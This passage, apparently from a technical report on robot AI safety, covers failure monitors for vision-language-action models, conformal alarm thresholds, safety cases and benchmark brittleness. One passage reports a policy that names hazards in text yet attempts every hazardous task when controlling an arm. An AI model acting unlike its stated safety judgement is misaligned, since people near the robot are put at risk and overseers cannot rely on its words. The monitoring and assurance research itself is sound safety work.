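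To judge the timing of the alarms, a person watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised the alarm earlier than the person did. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so SAFE is presumably detecting a difficult task or starting position, not a mistake. This is still useful because the safest time for a robot to decline a task is before it starts. The examples from the real arm are less encouraging, with one alarm coming after the robot had frozen and another after the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late can stop the robot from continuing, but it can't prevent the falling object from injuring someone below.

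Others have since improved on this approach. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) attached simple detectors to the inside of π0.5. These matched or beat monitors that use a separate vision-language model, both in simulation and on real robots. They also did at least as well as methods trained on recorded failures, without needing those recordings. This matters because collecting failures means letting a real robot fail.

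### Watching the movements instead

A company that rents a closed model can record the commands it outputs, even though it can't inspect the model's internal numbers. In *How VLAs Fail Differently* (May 2026), Gupta studied 450 simulated episodes with three policies. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block into place on a flat surface, and ACT passed a cube between two arms with a total of 14 joints. For some of the runs, Gupta checked which features of the commands distinguished failures from successes.

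| Signal (ROC-AUC) | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often joints reverse direction | 93% | 79% | 91% |
| Jerkiness | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| Breaches of a speed limit | 69% | 41% | 52% |

Dithering, where the robot keeps reversing, was associated with failure in all three policies. Speed limit breaches were almost useless as a warning. With Diffusion Policy, successful runs broke the limit slightly more often than failed ones because they contained larger and more confident movements. Speed limits are still worth having because they reduce the force of a collision, whether or not the task is going well.

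Despite the paper's title, none of the three policies is a VLA model as this report uses the term. They are small networks trained by imitation learning, with 37 to 262 million parameters, and Gupta says the result remains unverified for OpenVLA and π0. The signals also summarise complete episodes, so although failed runs contain more reversals, the results don't establish whether the reversals come early enough to act on.

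Work on larger models suggests that the result partly extends to them. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on two signals: how far each action chunk disagrees with the previous one where they overlap, and how large the commanded movements are. They tested it on OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T. Using only the first quarter of each run, the network scored 71% to 76% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 59% to 71% for a version of SAFE. They argue that a model's internal numbers mix up what the scene looks like with how the robot is behaving, so a detector that uses them learns too much about its training scenes.

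Without such training, the signals are weaker. In tests on four large VLA models, simple averages of unsteadiness in the robot's commands and movements scored only 59% to 66%. Gu and colleagues tested a measure of disagreement between chunks on their real arm, and it scored 45% on familiar tasks and 38% on unfamiliar ones, which is worse than guessing. None of these studies measured direction reversals. Indecision probably does accompany failure in large VLA models, but Gupta's 90% figures shouldn't be expected to carry over. No signal of this kind can catch a robot that moves smoothly and decisively towards the wrong object.

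The tests on four large models come from Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, whose main idea is to look at where the arm goes. They borrowed a method from software debugging, in which programmers find faulty lines of code by checking which lines run mostly in failed tests. VoxelSBFL divides the robot's workspace into small cubes and counts how many failed and successful runs passed through each. If 40% of failed runs and 10% of successful runs enter a cube, one common formula gives it a suspiciousness of

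$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.1}=0.8.$$

A new run is then rated as suspicious as the most suspicious cube it enters. Across 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object, the best of 34 formulas scored 70%. A measure of how far the arm strayed from an ideal path scored 76%, but it requires knowing exactly where the object is.

A cube associated with failure may not cause it, since the arm may pass through that cube to reach objects in awkward places. The map also became less accurate when Kanwal and colleagues applied it to a different task, and their tests scored complete runs, so it is not yet ready to warn of failures during a run. It seems more useful to developers, who can see where a robot tends to fail and collect more demonstrations there.

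### Warnings that come before the point of no return

An alarm ten seconds before the end of a run may be too late to prevent failure, because the robot may have knocked the pot out of reach a minute earlier. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore measured warning time relative to the point of no return, when failure became unavoidable. They ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, restored the simulator to saved moments from failed runs, and let the model try again from each, usually four times. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which at most a tenth of these attempts succeed. With four attempts, that means none succeed.

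One failure predictor uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the robot was typically stuck beside an object without lifting it. Of the 30 runs in which feature 1578 was most active, 28 succeeded, and the robot was carrying something to a basket. This could make alarms more helpful, since an operator learns more from "stalled beside the pot" than from a failure score of 0.9. But the descriptions, which a vision-language model wrote, vary in quality, and one matched the wrong clips more often than the right ones.

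The table gives the results at three alarm thresholds for runs that Rogers and colleagues had held back.

| Alarm when estimated failure probability reaches | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these settings is good enough for a robot working near people. The first interrupts most successful runs, and the last does not flag two thirds of failures in time. The estimates are rough because they rest on 51 failed runs. They also reflect only whether OpenVLA could recover by itself, and a person might still rescue a run that it could not.

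### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Each detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Most of these detectors set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recorded runs and provides a mathematical guarantee. *ActProbe* uses the simplest version.

Engineers first finish training the detector and leave it unchanged from then on. They then record $n$ new successful runs and note the highest score in each. Next they choose $\alpha$, the share of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm, and sort the $n$ peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak in position

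$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 95th. In use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score goes above this value.

The reasoning behind the promise is short. Suppose the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the 99 recorded ones. Its peak is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. Therefore

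$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{success})\le\alpha.$$

SAFE uses a more elaborate version, in which the threshold changes during the run, but the promise has the same form.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Gu and colleagues write that a score above the threshold lets them declare a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$". With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is easy to misread as a claim that 95% of alarms are correct. The calculation doesn't establish that, because it uses only successful runs.

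Even this narrow guarantee depends on the new run resembling the recorded ones. If a warehouse installs different lamps or begins to stock glossy boxes, every score may rise, and the monitor will raise false alarms. Scores may also fall, and the monitor will then miss failures. This problem, called distribution shift, also makes the VLA model unreliable, so the monitor is weakest when it is most needed. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones, false alarms exceeded the guaranteed rate in three of five set-ups.

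Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a detector to pick out the steps just before a failure, using runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. It scored 97%, though on the same tasks and starting positions used in training. The score dropped to 69% when the camera image was shifted sideways instead of partly covered.

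The obvious remedy is to calibrate on more varied runs. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibrating SAFE. They compared the new detector with the original using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that rises as more failures are caught and falls with false alarms. On a real arm running π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because well over half of the test runs failed. With π0-FAST, the new detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for calling every run a failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike the ones they added.

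### Why most alarms can be false

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alarms are correct. If a fraction $p$ of runs fail, and the monitor flags a fraction $d$ of the failures and a fraction $f$ of the successes, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

Landeg and Tambe tested their detector on 2,772 recorded runs of π0.5, of which 135 (nearly 5%) failed. At the stricter threshold, it flagged 80% of the failures and 2% of the successes, or about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. Lowering the threshold caught 96% of the failures but flagged 6.1% of the successes, or about 130 correct alarms and 161 false ones, so more than half of the alarms were false.

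A robot fit for work near people should fail much less often than that. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor keeps the stricter rates. In 10,000 tasks, the monitor catches eight of the ten failures and raises about 200 false alarms on the 9,990 successes. Only about 4% of its alarms (8 of 208) are correct. This share shrinks as the robot improves, even if the monitor stays the same.

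For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Conformal calibration can guarantee that rate only with at least 1,249 successful runs recorded in the conditions where the robot will work, and the higher threshold needed would miss more failures. The false-alarm rate also has to be measured per run rather than per step. Mahato and Ren set their threshold so that 5% of steps would exceed it, and since a run has hundreds of steps, their best detector raised an average of 3.3 warnings per undisturbed run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, as only 57 of the 100 undisturbed runs succeeded, but operators would not tolerate this many for long.

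How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If the arm just backs up and tries again, it loses only a few seconds, which is why Landeg and Tambe could tolerate so many false alarms. But unnecessary retries can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded, and this can outweigh the benefit of the failures rescued. On one group of tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time, so spoiling 1% of its successes would have cancelled out the rescue of every failure. With a low threshold and long retreats, their method reduced π0.5's success rate on the long tasks from 94.7% to 92.8%.

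### What has to happen after the alarm

An alarm can prevent harm only if it leaves enough time to respond. If the simulated robot executes 20 steps a second, as it did in the delay tests by Wen and colleagues, the 70-step warning from OpenVLA's strictest setting lasts 3.5 seconds. That is plenty of time for a brake to act, but short for a person who has to look up, understand the scene and take over. The alarms also warn of task failure rather than injury, because all the detectors whose training this section describes learned from whether the robot completed its task. One of the 13 real tasks in the SAFE tests was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the knife passed a centimetre from someone's hand and reached the plate, the run would count as a success, and the detector would be trained not to raise an alarm. Detecting such a danger requires a monitor trained on harm, for which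 there are far fewer examples, or a sensor that measures the distance to the hand.

The robot also needs a safe state to enter. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a monitor that detects a frozen or delayed picture by comparing what the camera shows with how the arm has moved. When the monitor can repair the input, the robot carries on, which raised success under visual delay by 9.8 percentage points. When it can't, because the camera keeps replaying an old image, the robot begins a limited shutdown procedure, and it did so in time in every trial. This division is sensible, but somebody has to design the shutdown for each machine and load. Backing up isn't automatically safe either. Landeg and Tambe's arm reopens its gripper when it retreats past the point where it grasped something. It also retraces its path without checking whether anyone has stepped in the way, a hazard that can't arise in their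 simulator.

If the response is to call a person, that person has to be paying attention. At the failure and false-alarm rates in the example above, an operator responsible for 20 robots that each perform 60 tasks an hour would receive about 25 alarms an hour, of which one is real. Checking them all is feasible, but after a morning of false alarms many people would start to dismiss them by reflex. Surgeons who supervise robots and people who remotely assist driverless cars face a similar problem.

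Even someone who watches closely may not know when to step in. The person who labelled the SAFE videos could easily identify failures that involved broken objects or dangerous movements, but a frozen robot might recover on its own, and one that keeps missing its grasp might succeed on the next try. In such cases the instructions were to mark the failure only after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had tried several times. This rule is reasonable for a missed grasp, but if an arm were pressing on someone's hand, an operator who followed it would step in several seconds too late.

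## Arguing from a safety case and counted outcomes

Developers who combine safety layers, training and monitors still have to work out which hazards each safeguard covers and which remain uncovered. Supporters of a fourth view of assurance want developers to write this reasoning down as a safety case, show it to people who may object, and then count outcomes once the robot is at work.

### Why no single safeguard is enough

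Each of the other three approaches leaves gaps. A scanner can't detect that a can holds bear repellent, training only lowers the average rate of harm, and a monitor's alarm is little use unless the robot has a safe state to enter. Combined on one robot, the three might cover each other's gaps, but they might also all fail at the same cluttered shelf if the clutter blocks the scanner, differs from the training data and distorts the monitor's scores.

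Tests of the separate components can't show which of these will happen, because the outcome depends on the site and the task. A buyer needs an argument that starts from the ways people could get hurt and shows what prevents each one and how reliably. Outsiders should see it too, because the people who built a robot have trouble noticing what they forgot. For example, they might assume that nobody enters the robot's area during operation, when a warehouse supervisor may know that people go in every night to pick up dropped boxes.

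Counting injuries and near misses after deployment tests the whole safety case, including assumptions that nobody wrote down. But for rare harms, a useful count takes a long time, and the robot puts people at risk in the meantime. Developers therefore need the safety case to justify deploying the robot before the count can show whether they were right.

### Goals, strategies, context and evidence

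Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram with four main elements. A *goal* is a claim, such as "the arm does not injure people in the packing area". *Context* gives the conditions under which the claim should hold, including the floor plan, the heaviest box and the version of the VLA model. A *strategy* explains how smaller goals together support the larger one, for instance by addressing each known hazard separately. One smaller goal might be that the arm stops before it reaches anyone who walks in. Engineers keep splitting goals until *evidence*, such as measured stopping distances, can support each one directly.

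This layout lets critics challenge specific parts of the argument. They might accept the stopping distances but object that the strategy leaves out falling boxes, or that the context is limited to dry floors.

The best-known standard of this kind for self-driving vehicles is UL 4600. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from claims and lists many topics for developers to consider. Its main example is cars, but its framework is meant for autonomous systems in general. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers the older road-vehicle standards on functional safety and safety of the intended functionality to be insufficient for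 highly automated cars.

UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who worked with UL to develop it, says the safety-case approach gives a fast-changing technology the flexibility it needs. The drawback is that developers choose both their claims and their evidence. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements in its scope statement as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

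UL 4600 covers a whole vehicle. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for assuring the learned component inside such a system. The method's six stages cover the component's role in the system's safety, safety requirements, training data, training, testing and installation. Each stage adds evidence and a section of the safety argument, and engineers may have to return to any earlier stage after a bad test result.

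The requirements stage is hard to apply to a VLA model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must detect pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. Engineers translate this into a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% too large in any dimension. A VLA model outputs movements and may never draw such a box, so the requirement has to concern the movement itself, for instance that the arm must never approach a person too fast to brake in time. Engineers can write that requirement for distance and speed, but they would struggle to write one for every way of handling a knife.

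AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, including the acceptable level of risk, and records their correctness as an assumption. It focuses on models that learn once from labelled examples, mainly classifiers. It calls for 34 items of evidence, so applying it takes considerable work even for a narrow function. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to the learned part of a system that brakes for pedestrians.

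### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, a method for cars that passengers direct in words. A passenger may tell the car to reverse or overtake at the wrong moment, and RAISE addresses this hazard, which other self-driving software doesn't have. The paper's example is SimLingo, which drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator.

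They started with the car industry's usual hazard analysis. They listed five functions that SimLingo should perform, including processing the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also listed nine driving situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. They considered how each function could fail and what would happen in each situation. They rated each outcome by how severe it would be, how likely it was and how well someone could control it, and set safety goals for the hazards with the highest priority.

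The usual analysis deals only with harm. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is harmless. Without them, a car that refused every instruction could satisfy the analysis.

They then made two reusable templates. The Reject Instruction pattern splits the goal of rejecting dangerous instructions into smaller goals for particular situations, such as at an intersection. The Accept Adequate Instructions pattern does the same for accepting safe ones. "Turn left" can belong under either pattern, depending on the traffic. To build a complete case, an analyst starts with a top goal, fills in the patterns, splits the goals further where necessary, and searches the system's documentation for evidence to support each of the smallest goals.

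The top goal in the finished case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context includes the CARLA simulator, a camera as the sensor, and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

RAISE organises the questions well, but the research on SimLingo leaves important ones open. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, trained the model to reject unsafe instructions by giving it several possible manoeuvres for the same scene, each labelled as safe or unsafe. They did not report how often it refuses, which is the most important number for judging whether it meets the goal of rejecting dangerous instructions. The labels are also weak because they come partly from a collision check in which all other vehicles replay their recorded paths, so none of them brakes or swerves in response to SimLingo.

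The evidence that SimLingo accepts safe instructions is also mixed. U-turns are one of the nine situations in the hazard analysis, but Renz and colleagues found that SimLingo could not follow "Do a U-Turn", which was missing from its training. In one of the Language2Drive tests by You and colleagues, it succeeded when told "Turn left at this intersection" but failed the safety check at the same junction when told "Take the left turn at the junction" or "At this intersection, go left". There was only one run per wording, so chance may explain some of this difference.

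Estimates of how often SimLingo can follow either of two opposed instructions also vary, so someone compiling a safety case could choose whichever figure they liked. The Language2Drive results range from 1% to 36% of pairs, depending on the criteria, and *Cartender* (2026), which scored predicted routes, reports 50%.

### What a case based on a simulator leaves out

The context of the SimLingo case is CARLA, so its claim is about a simulated car. Even a perfect record in CARLA would not show how a real car copes with glare on a dirty lens or worn tyres on wet leaves. Real pedestrians watch the car and may step out because it seems to be slowing down, rather than at random. Researchers wrote the instructions used in the tests, so the results can't show how often passengers will give dangerous instructions or how they will word them.

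SimLingo's record is far from perfect. It completed 67% of Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long, without an infraction. It avoided collisions and stayed on the road in 41 of 60 simulated runs through scenes reconstructed from real roads.

A simulator's scoring system can also distort researchers' goals. For CARLA's public leaderboard, Renz and colleagues entered a version of the model without language and made it stop after 2,100 metres, because on long routes further infractions could lose more points than further progress would gain. Yu and colleagues say that SimLingo should accept safe instructions partly to avoid too many penalty points. Avoiding penalties is reasonable in a competition but has little to do with protecting a passenger.

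Simulated tests are more useful for finding faults. Engineers can stage a dangerous overtake thousands of times without hurting anyone, and a car that hits pedestrians in simulation is clearly not ready to drive near real people.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes $n$ trials without failing. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability of failure $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

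$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the exact bound as 13.9% after 20 such trials and 5.8% after 50. A developer who reports 20 successes out of 20 therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the robot fails one time in eight.

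If some trials fail, the developer needs to run more. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that it takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time.

*Physical AI* notes that robot trials are often not independent, because they share a set-up or an operator. If a robot completes 1,000 clean trials, 100 on each of ten shelf layouts, the rule gives a bound of 0.3%. But if the layout entirely determines whether the robot succeeds, the developer has only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

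In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Waymo has since driven distances comparable to the first figure, with recalls along the way, but it did so by carrying passengers on public roads.

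### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

Developers usually report how often a robot completes its task, while a safety case needs to know how often it endangers someone. Consider a robot that makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds at 96% of them. It fails

$$60\times 0.04=2.4$$

times an hour, mostly in harmless ways, such as closing its gripper on air. Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. (That level applies to protective equipment and not to whole robots, but it indicates the scale.) The share of task failures that may be dangerous is then

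$$\frac{10^{-6}}{2.4}\approx 4.2\times 10^{-7},$$

or about four in ten million. Even if the robot succeeded 99.96% of the time, only about four in 100,000 of its failures could be dangerous.

Successful attempts can be dangerous too. This robot completes 57.6 tasks an hour, so even if none of its failures endangered anyone, at most one success in about 58 million could be allowed to. Current robots fall far short of that. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four policies and found that 23.9% of all runs completed the task while breaking a safety requirement.

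Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, checked simulated runs of seven policies against rules about the whole movement. For example, a robot may not reach into a half-open drawer, and after touching raw food it must be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl. They divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, so that a robot would not look safe merely because it did very little.

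Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, so making robots more competent should prevent some harm. But successful runs also had violations, and when robots plated or served food, the rate was higher in successful runs (about 10 per 100 occasions) than in all runs together (about 6). Policies with higher success rates were consistently safer on the LIBERO tasks, but not on a more complex set of kitchen tasks. Many of these violations would injure nobody, so the rates can't be used as injury rates, but they do show that a high success rate doesn't reliably indicate safety.

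By the 3/n rule, showing that a robot stays below one dangerous failure per million hours requires three million hours without such a failure. A thousand robots working 5,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in about seven months, but they would expose people to an unknown risk throughout. The hours also have to be relevant. *Physical AI* says claims about rare events require counts of exposure, and a warehouse where nobody goes near the robots provides almost no exposure.

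A safety case can make the problem manageable by splitting the number up. Suppose at most one task failure in 1,000 sends the arm towards a person, and the safety layer fails to stop at most one such movement in 10,000. The rate of dangerous failures is then at most

$$2.4\times 10^{-3}\times 10^{-4}=2.4\times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour},$$

about a quarter of the limit. Engineers could test the first figure with dummies in place of people. They would need about 3,000 task failures, none of them towards a dummy, and the robot would produce that many in 1,250 hours. The second figure would take about 30,000 staged stops without a miss.

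However, this multiplication assumes that the safety layer is no more likely to fail when the model does. If the clutter that misleads the model also tends to hide workers from the scanner, the layer might miss one movement in 100, and the rate would then be 24 times the limit. Neither test would reveal this, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the failures are independent.

### When old evidence stops counting

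All these calculations assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Installing an unchanged robot at a new site can break that assumption. Suppose the robot fails once in 10,000 attempts in quiet aisles and once in 100 in crowded ones. At a site where 1% of attempts take place in crowded aisles, it fails about 0.02% of the time. At a site where 30% do, it fails about 0.3% of the time, or about 15 times as often.

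A developer who has recorded results separately for quiet and crowded aisles can recalculate the failure rate for the new site. This works only if the categories capture the differences that matter and the new site adds no unfamiliar conditions. There may also be little evidence for crowded aisles. Only about 100 of the 10,000 attempts at the first site took place in them, and even if none of those failed, the upper bound on the failure rate in crowded aisles would be 3%.

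A model update changes the failure rate itself. For statistical purposes, a retrained VLA model is a new machine, and its count of clean trials starts again at zero unless the developer can connect it to the old one. One way is to show that the two models nearly always behave identically. If $q$ is the share of runs in which their commands would differ at any point, then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+q,$$

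because the new model would reproduce the old outcome in every other run. With 3,000 clean trials, $p_{\text{old}}$ is at most 0.1%. To keep the new bound at 0.2%, the models may differ in no more than one run in 1,000. Engineers can estimate $q$ by feeding recorded images to the new model, since both models would receive the same images until their commands first differed.

Two trained networks almost never output exactly the same numbers, and a small difference in a movement can grow as the run continues. After substantial retraining, most runs may differ in some way that matters, which would make the inequality useless.

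Evidence about parts that the update doesn't affect is easier to keep. The stopping distances measured for an arm and its scanner still hold after retraining, provided the new model doesn't move faster or carry heavier loads than the tests covered. The context entries help here too, since they list which evidence depends on the model version and which on the site. (Regulators of medical devices can approve some planned changes in advance.)

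Developers can also require each new version to pass a fixed set of tests before release. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes one such set, run in simulation. A policy must grasp successfully at least 92% of the time, drop no more than 3% of objects and have no collisions. Its cycle time can be at most 1.1 times a baseline, and its rate of missed grasps at most 1.2 times. These tests will stop an update that makes the robot much worse, but passing them is weak evidence of safety. At 60 attempts an hour, a 3% drop rate means nearly two dropped objects an hour, and a record with no collisions is weak evidence if there were few trials. Relative limits also allow gradual decline. If each release became the baseline for the next, five releases in a row could pass while the rate of missed grasps rose to 2.5 times its original level.

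### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop once they have enough. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

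RAISE is open to this objection. Analysts following its procedure are told to find evidence that supports each goal, but the procedure has no step for finding evidence against it. Yu and colleagues do, however, invite analysts to fix deficits they notice in the patterns.

Testing can be biased in the same way. A robot that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. If its developers run the series five times, making small changes between runs that don't lower the failure rate, the chance of at least one series without a failure is 89%. The safety case might then cite only that series.

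Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers should look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list these reasons and become more confident in the claim only as they rule them out.

Six exploratory tests by You and colleagues provide a defeater for the goal that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, and it attacks the claim itself. The instructions included parking in an occupied bay, following another car too closely and overtaking when it was unsafe. SimLingo never carried out the prohibited act, but it failed the safety check in all six tests and did not respond properly in either of the two that called for a refusal. Six tests are too few to estimate a rate, but anyone who makes the claim must account for these failures.

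A defeater can also be a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that safety labels assume other drivers never react. Or it can be a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows, even if the evidence is accurate. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a policy could describe in text the harm that a task might cause, such as children cutting themselves on a knife in a toy basket. When it controlled a robot arm, it attempted all 15 hazardous trials and completed four. A safety case that cited its written answers would have accurate evidence that the policy can describe hazards, but not that it avoids them when acting.

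Yu and colleagues mention research that uses language models to suggest defeaters. This could widen the search, but somebody still has to decide when a defeater has been answered, and a developer who wants to release a product is poorly placed to do so. An outside assessor with access to the failed trials would be a better judge.

Accidents and near misses can reveal defeaters that nobody thought of. They can also refute a claim much faster than a clean record can support it. Supporting a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours without one. But if the true rate were that low, the chance of two or more dangerous failures in a fleet's first 100,000 hours would be less than one in 200. Before release, developers can make two failures in those hours a threshold in the safety case and state what they will do if the fleet reaches it, so that it is harder for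 them to dismiss two early failures as bad luck.

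## Whether laboratory results predict performance in the world

Most of the evidence for all four views of assurance comes from simulators and laboratory tests. SafeVLA was trained in simulated homes, Landeg and Tambe tested their monitor on LIBERO, and the safety case for SimLingo is based on results from the CARLA simulator.

People use laboratory results to make three claims. The first is that a test ranks models correctly, so the higher-scoring model will also do better at work. The second is that the test predicts a success rate, so a robot that succeeds 90% of the time in the laboratory will do about as well in a warehouse. The third and most demanding is that it predicts how often the robot will do something rare and harmful. A ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two robots, but a safety case requires a prediction of how often rare harm will occur.

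### How LIBERO came to reward memorisation

Researchers built LIBERO in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. VLA developers now use it as a general benchmark, and nearly all report a score on it. They train a model on demonstrations of LIBERO's tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and then test it on the same tasks.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, set out the problem formally. A task has an instruction $l$, visual surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, a set of objects $\mathcal{O}$, starting positions $R_0$ and a rule $G$ for judging success. In LIBERO, the test version of a task typically has

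$$l'=l,\qquad \mathcal{W}'=\mathcal{W},\qquad \mathcal{O}'=\mathcal{O},\qquad G'=G.$$

Only the starting positions differ between training and testing, by shifts too small to see. A model that repeated the movement from its training would score well without locating the bottle.

LIBERO-PRO modifies the LIBERO benchmark by changing the objects' colour, texture or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the background and lighting. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, running each task 50 times. All three models scored above 90% on the original benchmark. When the objects moved or the task changed, success fell to or near zero, even if the new task used only familiar parts. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects had moved. The other changes reduced success less, but this is partly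 a bad sign, because rewording an instruction doesn't affect a model that ignores it.

The robots' behaviour is more revealing than their scores. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. This is dangerous near people, because the arm goes to the bottle's usual place even if somebody's hand is there.

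LIBERO-PRO is strong evidence that a high LIBERO score doesn't measure general skill. It is weaker evidence about what these models could learn, because LIBERO's demonstrations almost never show a bottle in a different place.

### Harder tests of current models

Models were already scoring low on varied scenes in 2024. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 1,000 randomly generated simulated scenes for each of four tasks. Average success was 12.4% at picking up an object, 6.0% at moving one object near another, 1.2% at putting one on top of another and 0.5% at putting one inside another. The best result on any task, 34.4%, came from a version of RT-1 whose developers had reported 92% on their own tasks. The simulator may explain part of that gap, since RT-1 had learned from real robots. The models repeated only 61.3% of their successes when the lighting changed,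 and 34.0% when the camera moved slightly.

Those models date from 2022 to 2024. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones on LIBERO's tasks with 22 kinds of added disturbance, including blurred images, faulty joint readings, late commands and distracting text in the instruction. Average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Some models did far worse than their average under particular disturbances. With even the mildest distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA lost more than 98% of their successes, while the other five models kept most of theirs. Severe motion blur had the same effect on π0.5, but TBD-VLA did little worse under severe blur than under mild blur.

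Disturbances changed the models' ranking less than their success rates. The same two models ranked highest with and without disturbances, and the same two ranked lowest. In between, AVA-VLA and CogACT scored almost the same without disturbances (95% and 94%) but 8 points apart with them (50% and 58%).

VLA-Arena, another simulated benchmark, trains models only on its easiest level and tests them on that level and two harder ones. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded 69% of the time on the easiest level and 26% on the hardest. The StellaVLA model, which receives one demonstration of each new task, succeeded 84% and 43% of the time. On long tasks, every method scored near zero at both harder levels.

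*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest of these tests, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real two-armed robots. The tasks include inserting tubes into a rack, remembering an object that has gone out of sight, and working among up to 25 irrelevant objects. The best of 30 policies succeeded 8.8% of the time in simulation. People controlling the same simulated arms succeeded 76% of the time, and people controlling the real ones never failed, so the tasks were feasible.

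π0.5 took part in all of these 2026 tests.

| Test | Success of π0.5 |
| --- | --- |
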